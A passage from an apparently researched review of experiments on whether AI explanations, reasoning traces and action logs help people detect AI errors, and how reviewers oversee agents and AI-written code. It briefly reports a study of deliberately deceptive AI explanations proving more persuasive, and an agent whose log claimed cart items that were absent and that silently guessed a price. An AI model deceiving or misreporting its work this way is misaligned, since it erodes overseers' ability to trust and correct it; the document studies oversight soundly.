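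- *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the gain in its title, but the researchers tested only cases in which the advice was correct. Any increase in agreement would have counted as an improvement.

### When people could see the whole formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, went further than a heatmap and showed some participants exactly how the model worked. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices using a simple formula. Some could see the formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom and square foot, while others saw only the price it produced. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

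To test whether people would detect errors, the experiment included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom, more than a million dollars for the three, and didn't account for how unusual the combination was. People who could see the formula had enough information to work out why the price was too high.

| Experiment | People | Procedure | Did people who saw the formula stay closer to the bad price? |
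|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess what the model will predict, see its price, then give an estimate | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate all the prices before seeing the model, then revise | No |
| 4 | 800 | See the model's price, then estimate; half get a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

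On ordinary apartments, where people would have done best to follow the model, they did not follow a visible two-part formula significantly more closely than a hidden eight-part one. In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured the weight of advice, a measure for numerical answers. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate, so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two formulas either. Stated confidence in the model was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale with the simple visible formula in the first experiment, but there was no significant difference in the second.

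Showing people the formula did not measurably help them use good predictions, and it made them worse at correcting a bad one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this harm to information overload. They think people busy with the formula paid less attention to the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, since one line of text pointing out the unusual layout removed most or all of the harm. The third experiment is weaker support because it differed from the first two in several ways, and because people who had already written down a sensible price also had a better number to start from.

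This case closely resembles that of the charity's donor list. In both, the clue was an accurate line among other accurate lines, and the reader needed a reason to look at the unusual case.

### What the meta-analyses add

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Effects were measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

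Explanations made almost no difference to these averages. The gain over people alone was 0.62 when the AI explained its answer and 0.65 when it did not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide the work between person and machine.

The data don't fully support that advice. The analysis used overall performance, and Bansal's beer reviews show that an explanation can help when the AI is right, hurt when it is wrong, and leave the total unchanged. The analysis also compared results across experiments that differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and only some of those experiments directly compared answers with and without explanations.

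*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later and larger analysis by the same team, covers only generative AI and found a different result. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Perhaps a language model's explanation is more useful than a row of highlighted words because it may contain steps or facts that help a person do the task. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these comparisons as exploratory. They report the link with explanations only for the comparison with people alone. Like the earlier analysis, this one does not separate right AI answers from wrong ones, so it does not show whether explanations affect how often people accept flawed work.

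### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give a few sentences of explanation with an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how those explanations affect users. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants treated longer explanations as a reason to rely on the answer, took contradictions as a warning, and asked for sources.

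In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers had prepared its responses in advance with real AI products, and they varied three things independently: whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each person saw all the combinations. The results differed for the two kinds of support:

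| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers | Confidence in one's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, but by less | Lower | Higher |

The explanation made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more selective, which is what a reviewer needs, plausibly because a link lets readers compare the answer with something the model did not write. With only an explanation, they can check little more than whether it is consistent with itself. Links don't always help, because AI products sometimes cite pages that do not support their claims, and people in an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite rarely clicked on the links.

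People became more confident in every case, even where they relied less on wrong answers, so confidence could not be used to tell which addition was harmful. People who saw either kind of support were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is a drawback if that question would have revealed the error.

People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. An earlier, smaller fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues had found much the same. The finding is encouraging, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally instead of inserting them, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. The explanations for the other nine wrong answers were consistent,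 so readers had no such warning.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) examined how well people can judge the reliability of a model's answer from its explanation. It compared people's confidence in the answers with the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to them. It scored both by calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and actual accuracy. People who read the model's standard explanations had a much larger error than the model itself, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated its accuracy. The model's internal probabilities therefore contained information about its likely mistakes that its explanations did not convey. Because the comparison is between people and the model, it does not establish that people would have judged better without the explanation.

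The most troubling evidence concerns explanations for false claims. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 people who assessed information, including news headlines, with an AI's help. The AI's false verdicts were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. The researchers produced the deception deliberately, whereas an agent's errors usually have other causes. But an agent that sincerely defends a mistake may produce similar text, which a reader would find just as hard to judge.

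A recent experiment found that showing an explanation after an AI's answer brought no benefit and did little harm. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Accuracy was 49.8 percent after the answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation, while confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so many people were rejecting good advice, and the explanation did not persuade them to take it. The published test statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants. The explanation also always came last, after people had answered twice, which would tend to reduce its effect.

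### When explanations helped and when they harmed

Explanations did the most good where the AI was usually right and people were using it too little. The clinicians with the accurate model are an example, although their extra gain from the heatmaps was only 1.5 points. In such a setting an explanation can be worth showing even if it never helps anyone catch an error. With b again standing for the share of work that is flawed, suppose that the explanation raises acceptance of correct work by x percentage points and of flawed work by y points. If accepting a flawed piece does k times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the explanation does more good than harm when:

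(1 − b) × x > k × b × y

If an agent gets a tenth of its work wrong, an explanation that only persuades, raising acceptance of correct and wrong answers equally, is worth showing as long as an accepted flaw does less than 9 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The one-sided explanations that Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested raised acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong ones by 3.8. If those figures carried over to this agent, the limit would rise to about 32 times. But the 3.8 has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the true rise were 18 points, the limit would drop to about 7, which many flaws in software or medicine would exceed. Acceptance of flawed work is therefore the most important thing to measure before deciding whether to show an explanation, but it is also what most of these experiments measured least precisely.

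Harm was most likely where people could not judge the answer themselves. Explanations of wrong answers misled people on the law questions but not on the book reviews, where the AI's mistakes were easy to see. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues fits this pattern. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments they cite used the same interface for three tasks and found opposite results on two of them. People who classified birds with 81 percent accuracy on their own reached 90 percent with an AI that scored 73 percent alone. On fake hotel reviews, where people scored 55 percent and the AI also scored 73 percent, they reached 69 percent together. People who know the subject seem to be better at deciding when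 to overrule the AI.

The visible pricing formula caused no measurable harm when people had given their own estimates first, or when a warning directed them to the odd feature of the case. Both changes brought the reader's attention back to the work without requiring a better explanation.

Finally, an explanation was more useful when it gave people something they could easily test. Sources and contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the heatmaps did not, even though they too revealed the fault. People need some training to see that a patch of colour is in the wrong place and to know what that implies, whereas anyone can see that two sentences conflict. Vasconcelos and colleagues, and separately Fok and Weld, have argued similarly that explanations reduce overreliance only if they make an answer easier to check.

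## Whether to show the model's reasoning

Models write reasoning traces because they tend to answer better when they work in steps. Unlike an explanation written afterward, a trace can include false starts, doubts and corrections, so a reader might hope to see where the work went wrong. But a trace can also be long and look like careful thought, which may lead a reader to stop checking.

In Palod and colleagues' exam-problem experiment, people who saw the trace accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. Other experiments have been less favourable, and in one, people who saw the full trace did worse than those who saw only the answer.

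### Ten law school questions

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI in a chat window at least once per question and could ask it as much as they liked. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right half of the time, so copying every answer would score 5 out of 10. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw the full reasoning trace, then had to press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning.

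| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of questions right | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Confidence in each answer (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw the AI's full reasoning trace got 0.72 fewer questions right than people who saw only the answer, with a margin of error of about 0.3. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that either kind of trace would raise scores. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more. People in every group thought they had got about eight questions right, and their estimates had almost no correlation with their actual scores.

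People who saw reasoning also found the AI more interesting and exciting to use, and those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people took a smooth, pleasant exchange as a sign that they were doing well. The reverse is also possible, since people rated the AI after the task and those who thought they had done well may have rated it more kindly. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, which matters when choosing reviewers.

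### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how well someone's confidence matches their results. It treats confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and the outcome as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then averages the squared differences over n questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A 90 percent confidence rating adds 0.01 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A person who states 50 percent every time scores 0.25, however many answers are right. All three groups had a worse average score than that.

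The full-trace group had the worst Brier score, but this mostly reflects its lower accuracy rather than a separate harm. The answer-only group got 61.8 percent of answers right, and the full-trace group got 54.6 percent. Someone who is 81 percent confident on every question would score about 0.27 at the first rate and about 0.32 at the second, which accounts for most of the gap between the two groups' scores. People with the trace were about as confident as people without it, and their confidence was about as poor a guide to which of their answers were right.

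### What else differed between the groups

The trace may not have caused the lower scores. OpenAI's GPT-5, which the other two groups used, provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model that exposes its complete trace. They picked questions on which the two models did equally well, but people could also ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have been worse at explaining an answer or correcting a mistake.

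The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues expected it to help because it gave people a chance to think before they saw the answer, so they consider their estimate of the harm conservative. But the button also let people skip the answer, so they may have missed some correct answers.

The scores also combine people's performance on right and wrong AI answers. People could average 5.46 by accepting all five right answers and correcting about 0.5 wrong ones, or by rejecting one right answer and correcting about 1.5 wrong ones. The full trace may therefore have made people follow more wrong answers or doubt more right ones. Fernandes and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because the average moved towards the 5 that the model scored alone. They also note that 35 percent of the full-trace group described mainly taking the chatbot's answers, compared with 27.5 percent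 of the summary group, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. The summary raised people's trust in the AI by 0.22 points. Their overall performance stayed about the same, with scores differing by 0.07 of a question and a margin of error of about 0.3.

### When the reader knows something the AI does not

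People who oversee an AI often have information that it lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether showing the AI's reasoning makes people neglect that information. They asked 752 participants to act as hiring managers and judge 40 invented candidates. For the first 20, participants saw scores for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula for who should be hired. The AI never saw this score, and the researchers told participants so.

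For each candidate, people made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw one or three paragraphs of reasoning.

| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
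| Agreed with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from first 20 to last 20 | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the extra score, since they agreed with the AI less often and became much more accurate. But people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often on the last 20 candidates, and their accuracy rose less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to rely less on what they knew.

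The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because reasoning also made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when the AI was more accurate than they were. That higher starting point makes the rise smaller, even if the later decisions are just as good. The agreement figures are more direct evidence, because the researchers designed the task so that the AI would be less accurate than people who had the extra score. Following the AI more often was therefore probably a mistake on average for those people, but the published agreement rates do not separate the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

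The reasoning that people saw was also heavily edited. Google's Gemini model produced the original trace, and the researchers had a model rewrite it. The long version had to give three reasons supporting the decision, written as if the writer were still working it out. The short version had to end in a clear decision and could not include phrases like "difficult to decide". Both versions are therefore closer to the one-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested than to a raw trace. The experiment is useful evidence about the polished summaries that many products show, but weak evidence about full traces.

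### What readers notice in flawed reasoning

None of these experiments controlled whether the reasoning contained a fault. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults in it. They took 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description, and had a model write step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then either left the reasoning intact, removed an important step, added a contradiction, or inserted a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied whether the final verdict was right, meaning that it matched the situation's label in the source dataset.

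Each of the 800 participants judged one case. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. Overall, 69 percent reported an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction and 66 percent when it contained an invented detail, but only 39 percent when a step was missing. When the reasoning had no error, 15.5 percent reported one.

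The appendix splits these rates by verdict:

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was wrong, people reported more errors in flawed reasoning, but also many more in reasoning that had none. The difference in reported errors between flawed and sound reasoning was no larger than when the verdict was right. Disagreeing with the result therefore made people more likely to criticize the reasoning but no better at judging it. A reviewer who reports that an agent's reasoning is faulty may only be objecting to its conclusion.

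Park and colleagues warn that people equate trust with agreement, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Average agreement fell from 4.21 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound to 3.38 when it contained an invented detail, but the verdict mattered far more. When the reasoning was sound, agreement averaged 5.86 for right verdicts and 2.54 for wrong ones. Relying on the verdict is understandable on moral questions, where most people have their own view, but the reviewer of a long technical task may not have one.

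People who missed a fault in the reasoning trusted the system almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who reported an error gave it an average of 1.99. Missing steps were the fault people were most likely to overlook while still agreeing with the verdict or trusting the system. They may also be the most common fault in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine reasoning by six models, it found missing steps in 56 to 68 percent of cases, though some of these steps may have been too obvious to mention.

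### Confident wording and the timing of the reasoning

Park and colleagues also changed how confident the reasoning sounded. People reported errors in 50.4 percent of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0 percent when it was neutral and 40.5 percent when it was confident. They interpret this as a fall in detection. But these averages seem to include the reasoning with no planted fault, because the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58 percent, so some of the fall may be a drop in false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, so confident wording probably made people miss some real faults.

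Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, added an explicit statement of certainty or doubt to the end of an AI's reasoning. They asked 68 people to judge the AI's answers to six factual questions. People accepted 96 percent of the answers when the statement expressed certainty, 91 percent when there was no statement about certainty, and 84 percent when it expressed doubt. The statement was unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, so it influenced people's judgments without helping them tell whether an answer was right.

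People also accepted fewer answers when the reasoning contained a mistake, 86 percent compared with 94 percent when it did not. In the published example, the AI is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers no, but the flawed reasoning first puts Miami in California. If the other questions followed the same pattern, reviewers who rejected answers because of the reasoning were rejecting correct answers. Sun and colleagues write that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning would have, but they had no group without reasoning for comparison.

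The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference to how often people accepted answers. They accepted 89 percent when it appeared at once, 95 percent when it appeared after a short delay, and 88 percent when they had to open it themselves. With only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) gives some reason to let people choose whether to see the reasoning. In an experiment with 96 users of a data-analysis assistant, explanations that people opened themselves took less mental effort than automatic ones, and lower effort was associated with better performance.

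### Whether readers can tell which step led to which

Many of Sun's participants said they read the reasoning to check the AI's logic. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people understand the connections between steps in traces that two models had written for simple maths problems. To find out whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

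Eighty university graduates answered 50 questions of this kind, each time choosing the influential sentence from four candidates with the rewritten sentence as a hint. They were right 29 percent of the time, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. Taking more time did not help. The most popular choice was right on only 40 percent of the questions. People did better with traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8 percent) than with those from Qwen-3 (20.9 percent).

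One question shows why the task was so hard. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the trace reaches the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably choose an earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model wrote much the same thing without that sentence, presumably because the problem states the distance.

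The experiment therefore tested whether people could predict what influences a model's next sentence, and they could not. It did not test whether they could spot a wrong calculation, which requires no knowledge of how the sentences influenced each other. Levy and colleagues' results are good grounds for doubting a reviewer who claims to know from the trace why an agent did something, but much weaker grounds for doubting one who uses the trace to check a calculation.

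### Why traces helped in one experiment and not in others

Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025), like Palod and colleagues, found a benefit. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, seeing an assistant's reasoning helped 84 people understand the data they were analysing more accurately, and may also have indirectly improved their work. However, scores were lower with full traces in Fernandes's experiment, and agreement was higher in Chen's.

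The results may differ partly because the studies scored success differently. Palod's participants only had to say whether an answer was right, so anyone who distrusted a wrong answer got full credit. In Fernandes's experiment, they also had to find the right answer among the remaining options, so a trace could make people more suspicious of wrong answers and barely raise their scores. Reviewing an agent's work is usually closer to Palod's task, because a reviewer can reject the work without knowing how to fix it.

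Readers' incentives explain less of the difference in results. Palod paid people for each correct judgement, whereas Fernandes promised a bonus for accurately estimating their own score, which gave them no extra reason to answer correctly. Chen also paid for each correct decision, yet people who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more. None of these experiments made readers face the consequences of a bad approval, as an agent's user often must.

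Length does not explain the difference either. Chen's participants agreed with the AI about equally often after one paragraph as after three, and Palod and Fernandes both showed people full traces and got opposite results. Still, adding text to make reasoning easier to check can fail. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided an AI's solutions to school maths problems into labelled steps that people could check one at a time, which made the solutions about three times as long. In an experiment with 80 people, those who saw this version rated it easier to use and more useful than ordinary reasoning. They judged 62 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance.

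Schröppel's less prominent result, on whether people noticed errors, is more worrying. Everyone saw two wrong answers, but only 13 of the 37 people shown the longer version recognised at least one as wrong, compared with 24 of the 43 shown the ordinary version. The difference is only borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that the labelled steps may have made errors harder to find, even though people liked them better.

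Perhaps raw traces help when they show signs of trouble. Palod's readers accepted few wrong answers when they found the trace unhelpful, and Park's noticed contradictions much more often than missing steps. Chen's edited reasoning showed little sign of doubt and raised agreement. But Fernandes's full traces were also raw, and readers rated them as matching the final answer more closely than summaries did. Palod's readers accepted no more wrong answers with summaries than with raw traces. To settle this, an experiment would have to use one model and one set of answers, keep the doubts in the reasoning for some readers and remove them for others, and report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

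The reader's knowledge is the most promising explanation. In Palod's experiment, people who thought they could solve a problem given more time judged 47.4 percent of answers correctly without the trace and 61.7 percent with it. People who had no idea how to solve the problem also did better with the trace, while those who knew the answer at once did worse. Fernandes's participants beat the AI by more than a question when they saw only its answer, so they were contributing some thinking of their own, and the trace may have displaced some of it. In Chen's experiment, reasoning slightly improved decisions when people knew no more than the AI, and it raised agreement with the AI most when they knew something important that the AI did not.

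This evidence is indirect, since Palod's participants rated their own knowledge and the other two experiments have the weaknesses already described. But it suggests that showing reasoning is most useful to reviewers who could not otherwise judge the work, and riskiest for those who have information the agent lacks. One of the charity's staff may know that hundreds of donors never gave an email address, but may not think of this after reading a sensible explanation of why matching by email is safer. A designer could ask such a reviewer what might go wrong with the task before showing them the reasoning.

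## What reviewers catch and miss in a log of actions

Most of the experiments described so far gave people one answer and some text about it. An agent's run can involve dozens of actions, and the reviewer has to decide which to look at. Studies of this kind of review are recent and mostly small. They show that people miss many faults even when they are free to check the log or the finished code.

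### Twelve users and a browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a web browser. All twelve knew about agents but had not used this one. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. Users could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. They ran three tasks at once, much as people leave agents working in the background. (The researchers went on to test other displays in two later studies.)

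The counts below leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical error.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The cart held fewer items than the log listed |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to an alphabetical file | 5 of 10 | In most cases, the agent did not scroll down to the recipes under the appetiser heading |
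| Work out what a family of four would save on four aquarium visits with annual passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent guessed the price of a youth ticket |

In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of the three arrived at the right answer. A total looks the same whether the price in it is guessed or real, so checking the arithmetic does not reveal the guess.

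The agent also made choices that the users had not thought about. Of the three users who noticed that ticket prices varied by day, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two users noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted default choices like these as correct unless the user had asked for something else, so they would have found more errors with stricter marking.

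In the failed pizza order, the user had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart in the browser, which was the independent evidence, held two. The log lines that Magentic-UI's users read describe the actions in words, which makes them closer to a running report than to a plain record of tool calls.

Some users noticed a fault but could not get it fixed, so the number of wrong results is not the number of errors users missed. But the way people checked would have let many faults through. Four of the twelve concentrated on the final result instead of the log, and another four looked further only if something in the result seemed unlikely. Checking this way cannot catch a fault that leaves the result looking fine. Nine users complained that the log was long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps.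 Three had doubts about how the agent was working but did not follow them up. One of them said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent had left the aquarium's official website.

### How developers say they review

Professional developers may read logs even less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers rarely followed a run as it happened, and most never looked for the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is partly because the developers handed over small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Some developers took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble.

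Most of the reviewing happened afterwards, and the developers described four shortcuts.

The reviewers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. "I just look at the plan," one said. This is risky because agents often abandon steps of their plans. But a departure from the plan is not much of a warning. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, how far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent interval 0.74 to 1.35).

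They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that if people guaranteed the quality of the tests, nobody would need to read the code. Several others pointed out that this shortcut is only as good as the tests.

The third shortcut was to skim the agent's output, reasoning or summary of the changes. One developer compared each piece of reasoning with the work that followed it to see whether the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". That tests whether the agent was consistent, but not whether it was right. The charity's donor list would pass this test because the work matches the reasoning perfectly.

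Finally, the developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had read every line and said the code "looked legit".

Not everyone always reviewed this way. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and others let agents run freely only on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were describing their own habits. The interviews therefore show how some experienced users say they review, but not how many faults they miss.

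### Code with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured the misses. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom had realised only after a visible failure that they had stopped checking. They then asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks in Python with a coding agent. Each person received two tasks of each kind:

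- The agent's code was correct and passed a set of automatic checks.
- The code had a silent defect. It broke one of the less obvious requirements but passed the checks.
- The code had a visible failure. The checks failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could hand it over, so they could not overlook a visible failure. The instructions told them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

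People resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In the other 43 cases (61 percent), they accepted the flawed code and handed it over. The average depends heavily on the choice of defects, since people resolved 75 percent in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest. Calculating d′ would also require the rate at which they accepted correct code.

| | Defect resolved | Defect not resolved |
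|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the solution, first three tasks (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the solution, last three tasks (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Own rating of thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of the time spent not typing | 62% | 43% |

People's confidence was almost useless as a warning of defects. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they handed over work with a defect.

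The difference in time is large, but it does not prove that people who look for longer find more defects, because those who found a defect also spent time repairing the code and testing it again. The thoroughness ratings have a similar weakness. Sixteen people resolved one of their two silent defects but not the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have led them to think they had checked more carefully.

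People who resolved a defect spent more of their time without touching the keyboard, probably because they were reading or thinking, so a reviewer who looks busy isn't necessarily reviewing well. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a defect.

### Where the checking broke down

Hardly anyone accepted the code without doing some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues coded what people asked the agent and what they tested, and followed each of the 71 reviews to the point where it stopped:

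| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The person checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The person tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The person produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not realise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
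| The person resolved the defect | 28 |

The hardest part was thinking of the right thing to test. Two thirds of the failures (29 of 43) came before the person had tested anything specific to the task. When people produced a result that exposed the defect, they resolved it in 26 of 35 cases.

One task shows why general checks were not enough. The code had to add up a club member's charges, some approved, some refunded and some cancelled, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass. An approved charge followed by a refund of the same amount would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero. The equivalent test for the charity is a list of two donors who have no email address, for which the agent's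 script would return only one donor.

Some participants also handed this part of the job to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle the edge cases, and another had it write the tests and then ran them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover and what they leave out. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the defect.

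People resolved more silent defects in the second half of the session, 18 of 35 in the last three tasks compared with 10 of 36 in the first three. They went beyond the required checks about as often in both halves, in about 92 percent of cases in the first and 91 percent in the second. But once they had exposed a defect, they recognised it more often, in 11 of 15 cases in the first half and 19 of 20 in the second. Their tests also seemed better targeted in the second half, although that difference could be due to chance.

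Practice may explain some of the improvement. But between the two halves, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and one person said the results made them suspect a trap. Ordinary reviewers seldom get such a hint. Even with it, average confidence on the tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

### After a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure did not make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. Within the same half of a session, they resolved 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the failure and 40 percent of those that came after it.

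Dissanayake and colleagues then divided the later defects by timing. People resolved 12 of 24 (50 percent) when the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people alert for a short time and that one success is enough to end that alertness. The difference is statistically significant, but the group with a correct task in between had only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

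The published figures also do not quite add up, since 40 percent of 35 defects is 14, but the two groups account for only 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18 percent. More importantly, if people's extra care had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39 percent, its level before the failure, but it fell to 9 percent. The correct task may have made people more trusting than they were at the start, or they may have been tired, because in this group the silent defect always came last of the three. The drop may also be due to chance. The finding justifies a larger experiment, but it is a weak basis for deciding how often reviewers need a reminder.

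### Programming skill and experience with agents

People who knew Python better found more silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17 percent of them, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent. Each person had two such tasks, so the beginners resolved about two defects in total. The trend across all 36 people was barely statistically significant.

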